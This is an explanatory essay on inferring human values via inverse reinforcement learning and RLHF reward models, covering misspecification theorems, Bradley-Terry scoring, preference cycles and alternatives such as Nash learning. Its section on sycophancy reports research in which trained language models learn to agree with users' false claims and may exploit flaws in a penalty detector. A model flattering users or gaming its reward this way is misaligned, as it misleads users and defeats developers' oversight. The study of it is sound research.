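Some imagined situations seem more informative than others. If Bob would stop smoking once he accepted the medical evidence, that would be a good reason to think he doesn't value it for its own sake. But anyone who reasons this way gives more weight to what Bob would do when well informed than to what he does now. Steinhardt and Evans mention the broader idea that people's choices are a better guide to their values after they have thought for a long time, consulted experts or tried the options. This is a plausible normative assumption, but they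 regard turning it into a safe and practical algorithm as an unsolved problem.

### Asking, looking inside and learning the biases

The simplest way to find out whether Alice cares about her paper is to ask her. Her answer is also an action, and an anti-rational Alice would give the same one. But assuming that people usually say what they want is much weaker than assuming that they usually do what is best for them, and it would be enough to tell us on the first day whether Alice cares.

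Asking people what they want works less well when they are unsure about their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their values changed with the order of the questions. In another study, Slovic and Tversky asked people which answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles were rational. People disagreed, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for the other side. If people construct some preferences only when asked, as Slovic later proposed, asking them directly may create an answer instead of revealing one they already had.

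We could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with an excellent hand who calls a bet from an opponent who has been betting very confidently. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may be in love with him, have judged from his manner that he has the one hand that beats hers, and want to flatter him by letting him win. She would reach the same call by different steps, so someone who could read those steps might be able to tell which she wanted. With a human player, however, the reader would have to know which activity in her brain represented the cards and which represented the opponent's confidence, which again requires interpretation.

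A third approach is to learn people's biases from data instead of guessing them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to stand in for the planner. This method needs a further assumption. Researchers can supply people's goals in some of the tasks, so that the network learns how people pursue known goals, or they can start the network close to noisy rationality and let training adjust it to systematic mistakes. Both assumptions are normative, but much weaker than assuming that Alice is optimal. Known goals are also easy to arrange in a laboratory, where an experimenter can pay people to reach a particular goal. According to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge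 is difficult.

The effort could be worthwhile, because a bias can be informative if the researcher understands it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example with two possible rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from the move which one they prefer. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the larger reward. A program that accounted for this optimism could infer the person's preference from a single step.

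### How wrong can the model be?

No behavioural model will be perfect, so a researcher needs to know how much a small error matters. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for three standard models. Two are optimal behaviour and the Boltzmann rule. The third assumes that people maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(R_t + \alpha H_t\big)\right],$$

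where R_t is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards. H_t is the entropy of the person's choice, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, so the person gets a bonus for being unpredictable. This may sound like an odd thing to want. But it can describe somebody with limited attention who takes a slower direct train because the faster route has connections that are easy to miss.

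Skalse and Abate suppose that a learner has unlimited data and finds a reward function that explains the person's behaviour under its assumed model. They then ask when the learner is sure to identify the best way for the person to behave and to correctly rank all possible ways to behave.

| Assumed model | Best behaviour is right if the person… | Full ranking is right if the person… |
|---|---|---|
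| Optimal | matches the model exactly | (no guarantee) |
| Boltzmann | sometimes takes every action, and the best ones most often | follows the Boltzmann rule with any β |
| Maximum entropy | meets a condition with no simple description | follows the maximum-entropy rule with any α |

The Boltzmann model is by far the most robust of the three if the learner only needs to know the best behaviour. The person's mistakes can follow almost any pattern, as long as the best action in each situation is still the most common one. Alice doesn't meet this condition, because if she wants the paper, the best action on each of the first eight days is to work, but she waits. The model is not robust to habits and biases that usually lead someone away from the best action.

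The results in the table also assume that the learner knows how the person discounts the future and how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner is wrong about either, none of the three models guarantees that it will get even the best behaviour right. In 2023 they wrote that a small mistake of this kind would presumably lead to a reward function close to the true one, but a year later they showed that this is not guaranteed.

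Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. Two reward functions at distance 0 rank all ways of behaving in the same order, and two at distance 1 rank them in opposite orders. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, then in every environment where actions make a difference, nothing guarantees that the inferred reward function will be less than 0.5 away from the true one. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about what actions lead to. These results cover all three standard models and many others.

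A small mistake about discounting can grow into a large one about what a person wants. Suppose an investor values next year's money at 95 percent of this year's, but a program assumes 94 percent. She can pay 1,000 now to receive 1,053 in a year. To her this is worth 1,053 × 0.95 − 1,000, or 0.35, so she invests. The program calculates a loss of 10.18, so it has to infer that investing gives her some other benefit worth at least that much to her. Costs and gains that cancel at one discount factor do not cancel at another, and the difference grows with the sums involved. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers every possible reward function, including those where such sums are enormous compared with everything else the person cares about.

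They also find that in any model where slightly different rewards produce slightly different behaviour, an arbitrarily small error in the predicted behaviour can lead to a distance close to 1. For example, if someone prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 and β is 1, the Boltzmann rule gives tea a probability of 50.25 percent. If they prefer coffee by 0.01, tea has a probability of 49.75 percent. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the inferred ranking.

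### A more hopeful bound

Hong and colleagues asked whether a better model of people always leads to a better estimate of what they want. Their first theorem is as discouraging as anything in Skalse and Abate's papers. It covers any assumed model, any set of recorded actions, and any environment where actions vary continuously, as they do with a steering wheel. In every such case, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. Yet using the model to infer that person's reward parameters gives a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

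They construct this person by adding a quirk at exactly the actions in the data. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines which numbers they like. The person follows the assumed model unless θ is below 0.001, in which case the person is a billion times more drawn to a tiny interval around the number they happened to pick. The interval can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes. Anyone who knew about the quirk would take that one choice as overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001, but the learner doesn't know about it and infers something else.

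Real people are unlikely to have biases aimed at whatever a researcher happens to record. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability, seen as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly speaking, if raising the reward for chocolate makes somebody less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla popular again. Under this assumption,

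$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

where θ* contains the true reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour π* and the assumed model π̃, averaged over the situations the person gets into. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the squared error in the rewards. (The squared error itself need not fall each time the model improves, because the formula only limits how large it can be.)

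Hong and colleagues give an upper limit on the divergence a wrong discount factor can cause, but this limit can be very loose. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, a true discount factor of 0.90 and an assumed one of 0.91, the limit is 4.4. By comparison, a model that assigns a 90 percent probability to an action people take half the time has a divergence of only 0.51. The limit is most useful when people don't look far ahead or when the error in the discount factor is tiny.

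Hong and colleagues' experiments had better results than these worst cases. In simple mazes, they varied how short-sighted a simulated person was and how far that person underestimated the chance of slipping in the wrong direction. Small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred rewards. They also recorded ten people playing a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then tried to infer the pad's position from the program's flights. They tested assumed models ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation itself, and the error was smaller when the assumed model was closer to the imitation.

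The game is a favourable test because it leaves only a single number to infer. The assumed models also improved by moving straight towards the true one, which somebody modelling real people doesn't know how to do. Still, Chan, Critch and Dragan studied a range of biases from psychology and, according to Skalse and Abate, also found that wrong models led to large errors and that making the models less wrong reduced them.

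The two sets of theorems are compatible. Skalse and Abate look for guarantees that hold whatever the person wants, so a single counterexample rules a guarantee out. Hong and colleagues limit the average error over many data sets, for bounded rewards and behaviour that satisfies their assumption. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption is opaque and that nobody has shown it to be typical. Hong and colleagues admit that it fails in a simple navigation problem, and warn that relying on the limit when the assumption is false could lead to catastrophic errors that go unnoticed. They also assume that only one setting of the reward parameters fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

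The two teams also measure error differently. If someone prefers tea by 0.01 and a program infers that they prefer coffee by 0.01, Hong and colleagues would record a squared error of 0.0004. Skalse and Abate would record the largest possible error, because the ranking is backwards. Hong and colleagues' measure is more sensible for a waiter bringing one cup, since the customer will hardly mind getting the wrong drink. But a small squared error is less reassuring when a machine uses the inferred rewards to plan in a new environment, because, as Hong and colleagues point out, some environments greatly amplify small differences between the inferred and true rewards.

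### Rewarding the boring days

The person with the boring task is an example of such amplification. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse what happens when a learner mistakes a little of the value of a goal for enjoyment of the steps towards it. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

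Their mathematical example has three states, which we can think of as ordinary life, studying and passing an exam. Ordinary life has a reward of 0, a day of studying −1, and passing a large reward, say 20. After passing, the person returns to ordinary life and waits 100 days on average for the next chance to study. The best plan is to study for one day whenever the chance comes, and then pass. Each cycle takes about 102 days and earns 19, or about 0.19 a day.

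Suppose that an assistant wrongly gives studying a reward of 1, only a twentieth of the reward for passing. Under these rewards, the plan that is actually best earns 21 every 102 days, or about 0.21 a day, while studying forever earns 1 a day. The assistant will therefore keep the person studying and never let them take the exam. The person's true reward is then −1 a day, the worst possible result.

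Marklund and colleagues show that a common way of learning rewards can produce this mistake. People compare short stretches of behaviour, and the learner assumes they are judging only what happens in each stretch. If they are also considering what each stretch will lead to, the learner assigns the goal's value to the steps towards it. With unlimited comparisons of single steps, the inferred rewards equal the long-run values, apart from a constant. In the three-state example, these rewards lead to the worst result.

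The example is deliberately simple, and Marklund and colleagues say their precise definition of the mistake is probably too narrow for real settings. They expect the problem to arise wherever rewarding states are hard to revisit and unpleasant but useful ones are easy to stay in, a description that fits much ordinary work.

### Revising the model until it fits

Skalse and Abate think it will never be realistic to create a behavioural model free of misspecification, "except possibly" in narrow domains. They recommend using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, checking the rewards it infers and combining it with other sources of data. They also suggest restricting which reward functions can be inferred, which could remove some of the worst cases, provided the true one is still allowed.

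The commenter on Steinhardt's post who expected a capable AI to give up on the straight line was more optimistic. They saw learning what people value as a full research project in anthropology, which needs an AI able to do scientific research. Such an AI would treat theories of human behaviour as hypotheses, so it wouldn't rely on a fixed behavioural model that could be wrong.

This is a good answer to Alice's first six days. If she finishes one paper after another on the last possible day, a model that gives her an even chance of working each day will predict her badly, and a learner that could revise its model would replace it. Hyperbolic discounting is already in the psychology textbooks. (Skalse and Abate leave open whether small errors about hyperbolic discounting are as dangerous as small errors about the exponential kind.)

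The learner might instead infer that Alice enjoys the excitement of a deadline. To test this, it could offer her an earlier deadline that she cannot change. A procrastinator who knows her own habits might accept, while somebody who likes working at the last minute has no reason to. Experiments like this can rule out many simple theories. But any theory that predicts Alice's actions will appear well-specified, and all four accounts in the table predict them. To reject the anti-rational Alice, the learner must use something besides predictive accuracy.

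The learner could get some help from how people explain one another's behaviour. If it were capable enough, it could predict that most people would call Alice a procrastinator. It would still have to assume that their judgement was right, but that one general assumption could replace many about particular biases, and people could examine and dispute it. They would have many reasons to dispute it in Bob's case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so the learner would also need to know whose judgement to follow.

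## Reward models: one score for many people's judgements

Companies that train language models usually learn what people want by showing somebody two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, rather than by inferring it from people's actions alone. They use many such judgements to build a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes it as the standard approach and divides it into three stages, the first of which is to train the language model on good example answers before building the reward model.

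In the last stage, developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where x is the prompt, y an answer, r its score, π the trained model and π_base the model before this stage. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^{βr} and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that the original model writes two answers equally often, and one scores 1 point more than the other. With β at 2, the trained model writes the better-scoring answer 88 percent of the time. So any error in the scores affects what millions of users read.

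### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The left-hand side is the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b. The equation is the Boltzmann rule from inverse reinforcement learning applied to two options, so the chance is 50 percent when the scores are equal and 73 percent when a scores 1 higher than b. It is also a random-utility model with a particular kind of noise.

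The formula gives each answer a single score, regardless of which answer it is compared with. The log-odds for A over B and for B over C therefore determine the log-odds for A over C. If people prefer A to B 70 percent of the time and B to C 70 percent of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 84 percent of the time. If they don't, the model is misspecified. The formula also rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

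The model also treats all annotators, the people who compare answers, as one population. Suppose half of them are careful and the other half click at random. The careful ones follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. They prefer A to B 90 percent of the time and B to C 90 percent of the time, so they prefer A to C 99 percent of the time. The random ones also follow the model, with equal scores for every answer. Together, the two halves prefer A to B 70 percent of the time, B to C 70 percent and A to C 74 percent. No single set of scores fits all three figures, although each half can be fitted separately with its own scores.

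### A cycle and its scores

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. If developers collect equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores are all equal. The reward model then predicts 50 percent for every pair and is wrong by 20 percentage points on each.

Now suppose they collect eight times as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair. The best-fitting scores become about +0.34 for A, 0 for C and −0.34 for B. The model now agrees with the majority on the heavily sampled pair, A and B, but it ranks A above C and C above B, although 70 percent of people prefer C to A and 70 percent prefer B to C.

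Such a lopsided sample can easily arise, because a language model usually writes the answers. If the model writes A and B eight times as often as C, and developers compare answers drawn at random, they will get this mixture of pairs. If the model had instead written A and C more often than B, C would have scored highest.

These scores are pseudo-true values, and like the slope of the straight line, they depend on where the data came from. The share of people who prefer C to A has a true value outside the model, but A's score is a compromise between comparisons that no set of scores can fit. Further training increases the effect of this compromise. If the original language model wrote the three answers equally often and β is 10, training it on the scores from the lopsided sample makes it write A 97 percent of the time.

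### Disagreement, cycles and real annotators

People who compare AI answers often disagree. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on such comparisons in 2022, had annotators who agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. But disagreement alone is no evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts it. If 84 percent of annotators preferred the better answer in every pair, two of them would agree 73 percent of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model could fit their judgements perfectly.

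Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, draws a stronger conclusion from such figures. Guo measures misspecification by γ, the largest gap between the true share of people who prefer one answer and the share that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts. Using two earlier studies of annotators, Guo puts γ between 0.06 and 0.14, so the model's largest error on any pair would be 6 to 14 percentage points. These estimates come from how much annotators disagree, but γ cannot be determined from disagreement alone. To measure it, a researcher needs many judgements of each pair among three or more answers and must check whether the log-odds add as the model requires.

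Cycles are more direct evidence. Raheja and Pochhi say cycles occur when different qualities decide different comparisons, but they don't say how often this happens. Many public leaderboards rank language models by Bradley–Terry scores, and Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* that cycles can bias such rankings.

A group can have a cycle even if all its members are consistent. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. (The 70 percent cycle goes slightly beyond this. A consistent person can agree with at most two of those three statements, so the three shares can add up to at most 200 percent, and 70 percent each makes 210. Some people's answers must go round in a circle.)

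### What pooling people computes

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out what a reward model learns when the data leave out something that affects people's judgements, such as who the annotator is or which of several goals the annotator had in mind. They call this missing information hidden context. They proved that, if all pairs of answers are equally common, the fitted scores rank the answers by their Borda count.

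The Borda count is an old voting rule. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, and the candidate with the most points wins. For comparisons, an answer's Borda count is the chance that it beats a randomly chosen alternative. To see why it appears here, consider the condition that the best-fitting scores have to satisfy for every answer a:

$$\sum_b w(b)\,\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b w(b)\,P(a \succ b).$$

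The proof covers the case where the weights w(b) are equal and a's comparison with itself counts as a tie. The right-hand side is then a's Borda count. The left-hand side rises with r(a), so an answer with a higher count must have a higher score. The same argument works if a language model writes some answers more often than others and developers pair them at random. The weights are then the frequencies of the answers, and the scores rank each answer by its chance of beating a random answer from the language model.

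The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose that 60 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60 percent of the time. B beats A only 40 percent of the time, but everybody prefers B to C, so B's average is 70 percent. With equal sampling, the Bradley–Terry score of B is about 0.3 higher than that of A. Without C in the comparisons, A would have scored higher than B.

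This result is defensible, since nobody ranks B last and 40 percent of people rank A last. But the developers got the Borda count by fitting a model that assumes everyone is alike, not by choosing it.

Pooled comparisons also contain little information about how much each choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, but a few can't afford college without a grant. If 80 percent of users choose the answer that leaves the grants out, mentioning them lowers the score by 1.39. The penalty is the same whether the other 20 percent mildly like reading about grants or would miss out on college if they didn't hear about them.

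### Comparisons that hide the groups

Knowing which groups the annotators belong to would help, but comparisons of two answers may not reveal this. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof, which they credit to Qin and colleagues, that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the hidden types of annotator and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

Two imaginary populations show the difficulty. In the first, half the people rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In the second, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. In both populations, people split evenly on every pair, so nobody could tell the populations apart from even an unlimited number of anonymous comparisons. Yet everybody's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second, so a developer looking for a compromise would have to choose a different answer for each.

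Asking people to pick the best of three would distinguish these populations, because nobody in the first would pick B and nobody in the second would pick A. The developer could also record who made each comparison. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C has in effect ranked all three, if their answers are consistent. Both methods take more of the annotators' time than scattered single comparisons do, and the second also requires the developer to keep records about individuals.

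### A reward that points the wrong way

Shapira and colleagues study when comparisons by annotators who like to see a user's beliefs confirmed will produce a reward model that favours agreement. They call a language model sycophantic if it agrees with a user's false claim.

Shapira and colleagues measure the annotators' bias by averaging the log-odds that people prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, over every such pair. They weight each answer by how often the original language model writes it. If the Bradley–Terry model is well-specified, this average equals the average difference in fitted score between the two kinds of answer. If it is misspecified, the two can have opposite signs, as they show with four answers. Answers a and b agree with the user, and c and d correct the mistake. People prefer a to b 49.1 percent of the time, a to c 41.4 percent, a to d 12.6 percent, b to c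 35.6 percent, b to d 98 percent and c to d 5.6 percent.

| Answer | How often the language model writes it | Chance of beating a random answer | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (agrees) | 10% | 43.2% | −0.274 |
| b (agrees) | 50% | 50.6% | 0.024 |
| c (corrects) | 30% | 53.6% | 0.145 |
| d (corrects) | 10% | 43.1% | −0.281 |

The measured bias is +0.316 in favour of agreement, but agreeing answers score 0.066 less on average than correcting ones. The scores rank the answers in the same order as the weighted Borda counts in the third column. Answer d beats answer a 87 percent of the time and answer c 94 percent of the time, but it comes last because it nearly always loses to answer b, which the language model writes most often.

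The reversal depends on how bias is measured, since the fitted scores go against one reasonable measure and agree with another. Correcting answers win three of the four matches between the two kinds, and the whole positive bias comes from b beating d 98 percent of the time, which has very large log-odds. Averaging the percentages instead of the log-odds, with the same weights, gives agreeing answers a 48 percent chance of winning. A simple check would catch the severe misspecification in this example, because the fitted model predicts that b beats d only 58 percent of the time.

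For milder cases, Shapira and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If all the probabilities, true and fitted, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the model's average error on these pairs is ε, then the score difference is at least

$$\text{measured bias} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

If the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 percent and the average error is two percentage points, the last term is 0.22. A measured bias of 0.3 towards agreement would then guarantee that the reward favours agreement, but a bias of 0.1 would not.

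Average scores determine whether a kind of answer becomes more or less common only when training is gentle. Suppose the original model agrees with the user half the time, all correcting answers score 1, and 99 percent of agreeing answers score 0. The remaining 1 percent score 5 by mistake. With β at 1, training slightly reduces the share of agreeing answers, to 48 percent. With β at 2, it raises the share to 97 percent, and nearly all of those agreeing answers are the wrongly scored ones. Errors in scoring rare answers barely affect how well a reward model fits its data, but they can largely determine what a language model learns from that reward model.

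Shapira and colleagues also tested three publicly available reward models on questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then had a separate language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

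The researchers produced the two kinds of answer with different instructions, so some of the difference in scores may come from an encouraging tone rather than agreement. The reward models also had at most about 7 billion parameters, and companies often use larger ones.

These results are consistent with a Bradley–Terry model that fits well. Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy comes from what annotators prefer, not from a failure to model their preferences. A reward model could predict every comparison with exactly the right probability, and a language model trained on it could still learn to flatter people. The reward model would be well-specified as a model of the annotators' approval, but substantively misspecified for a developer who wants to know which answer helps the user.

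As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. They calculate the smallest penalty that prevents training from making the language model more sycophantic. Applying the penalty requires a program that reliably detects such agreement, and a language model trained with the penalty may learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

### Does any departure multiply the data needed?

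Suppose there are n answers to rank and the two closest true scores differ by Δ. If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, the number of comparisons needed grows like n log n/Δ². In a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo claims that if the model is wrong by any amount γ, however small, the number jumps to at least the order of n²/γ².

The number of comparisons needed should increase somewhat. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 500 answers have 499 unknown score differences, and comparing A with B helps to predict how A will do against every other answer. Without such a model, each of the 124,750 pairs has its own unknown probability. In Guo's simulations with 500 answers, raising γ from 0 to 0.01 increased the number of comparisons needed from 19,412 to 387,241. With 100 answers, the number rose from 1,847 to 15,329.

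However, the formula n²/γ² can't be right for very small γ. It implies that a misspecification ten times smaller would require a hundred times as much data. But Guo's worst case allows any departure up to size γ, so a larger γ only adds cases and cannot make the task easier. A tiny departure should also be harmless. If γ is one in a million, there is at most a 0.2 percent chance that it changes any of 2,000 comparisons, so a method that works with 2,000 comparisons when the model is exactly right will work almost as well with this departure.

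Guo acknowledges that the jump concerns very large n, that for a fixed n it appears only when γ exceeds roughly Δ/n, and that simulations cannot test the jump itself. The proof sketch assumes an adversary who can choose a departure that cancels the information in most comparisons, and real annotators have no reason to behave that way. The simulations suggest that moderate misspecification can substantially worsen results, but the claim about "any" departure should not be relied on.

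Guo also claims that misspecification harms direct preference optimization more than it harms RLHF. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but it still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, as Raheja and Pochhi point out. With unlimited data and flexible enough networks, both methods choose scores to maximise the same likelihood, so they should end up with the same scores. It is hard to see why RLHF would have a lasting advantage.

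### Choosing a summary openly

If no true scores exist, developers can still choose how to summarise the comparisons. Frauen and colleagues do this to rank language models. They estimate the probability that people prefer one model to another, using any machine-learning method, and then use a formula to turn these probabilities into scores. The formula defines what the scores mean, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds.

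One of their formulas is a projection, which finds the scores whose differences come closest to the observed log-odds, measured by squared error. Since it gives every pair equal weight, the result for K items is simple:

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{b \ne a} \log\frac{P(a \succ b)}{P(b \succ a)}.$$

When the Bradley–Terry model is right, this gives the usual scores. For the 70 percent cycle, it gives every answer a score of 0, even if developers collect eight times as many comparisons of A with B. Extra comparisons make the estimate for that pair more precise but do not change what the scores mean. Frauen and colleagues also show how to calculate valid confidence intervals for such scores.

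Somebody still has to choose the formula, and the choice can change the ranking. For the four answers in Shapira and colleagues' example, the projection gives 0.83 to b, 0.22 to d, −0.47 to c and −0.58 to a. Answer d rises from last place to second, and the agreeing answers now have the higher average score. Frauen and colleagues' framework also covers the Borda count and a score based on how long a person would spend with each option if they kept switching to ones they preferred. They cite work in social choice theory, the study of voting rules, for the view that no ranking method is best in every respect.

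The projection is also very sensitive to near-unanimous judgements, and if everyone prefers one answer to another, the log-odds are infinite. Labelling the score accurately doesn't restore the information that a single score leaves out. If three answers all score 0, people could find them equally good, or they could have strong preferences that form a cycle.

### Letting answers compete

Another response is to do without scores. Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two language models. Both answer the same prompt, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. The aim is to find a language model π* that no rival beats more than half the time:

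$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \ge \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every } \pi.$$

For the 70 percent cycle, the solution is to write each answer a third of the time. A rival that always writes A beats B 70 percent of the time, loses to C 70 percent of the time and ties with A, so it wins half the time overall. The solution depends on people's preferences, and the number of comparisons collected for each pair doesn't affect it as long as the developers have enough to estimate each preference well.

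The first drawback is that developers have to predict the outcome for every pair of answers instead of one score per answer. A network that takes both answers as input can represent cyclic preferences, but it has more to learn and may itself be misspecified. Finding the solution is also harder than raising a score, although Raheja and Pochhi describe a newer algorithm that converges to it.

Nash learning also relies on an assumption about what people as a group want. In the population where 60 percent rank A, B, C and 40 percent rank B, C, A, it always chooses A, because a majority prefers A to each of the other two options. The 40 percent therefore always get their last choice. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair favours B, which everyone ranks first or second. The two methods can produce these different results from the same perfectly accurate record of comparisons,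 because only Nash learning lets a bare majority decide. More data cannot settle whether a bare majority should decide.

### Keeping more than one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that learns a probability distribution over possible scores for each answer, instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context matters. A developer can then train the language model cautiously, for example by ranking answers by a low score in their distribution instead of the average. An answer that most people like slightly and some find harmful would then rank below one that everyone finds acceptable.

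This helps detect disagreement, but separate distributions do not show whether the people who like one answer are the same people who dislike another. Daniel Halpern and colleagues suggested in 2025 that developers learn a set of reward functions instead. For every pair of answers, the share of reward functions that favour one answer should match the share of annotators who prefer it.

Such a set can match every comparison and still get people's rankings wrong. For example, if half the reward functions rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, the set matches the even splits in both of the imaginary populations above. But everyone's second choice in the second population is A, so B would be the wrong compromise there. Developers who want to give each group a suitable language model therefore need richer data than anonymous pairs, and a way to find out which group a new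 user belongs to.

### Standards in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that preferences do not capture the content of people's values, that people may have no settled ranking of very different goods, and that combining everyone's preferences into one score is the wrong goal for an AI system that serves many people. They propose that such a system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on.

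For the college adviser, a standard might require it to mention financial aid to any student who could need it, even though most users would rather skip that information. A standard of honesty would likewise forbid agreeing with a false claim, however much annotators liked being agreed with. Shapira and colleagues make the related suggestion of taking more of the feedback from explicit rules or other AI models, so that it does not inherit annotators' biases.

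Some standards also give a reward model a definite fact to predict. For example, whether an answer contains a false claim is usually a matter of fact that does not depend on any model, unlike how many points the answer deserves.

Other standards are much vaguer. A rule that an assistant should be honest but tactful doesn't determine which of two careful answers to a grieving user is better. Developers would probably ask people to compare the answers using the rule, and those judgements could again form cycles or hide differences between groups. Negotiating the standards also raises the problem of aggregation, because the parties must decide who takes part and what happens when they can't agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have people settle these questions by argument and agreement, whereas a developer who fits one score to pooled comparisons settles them without discussion.
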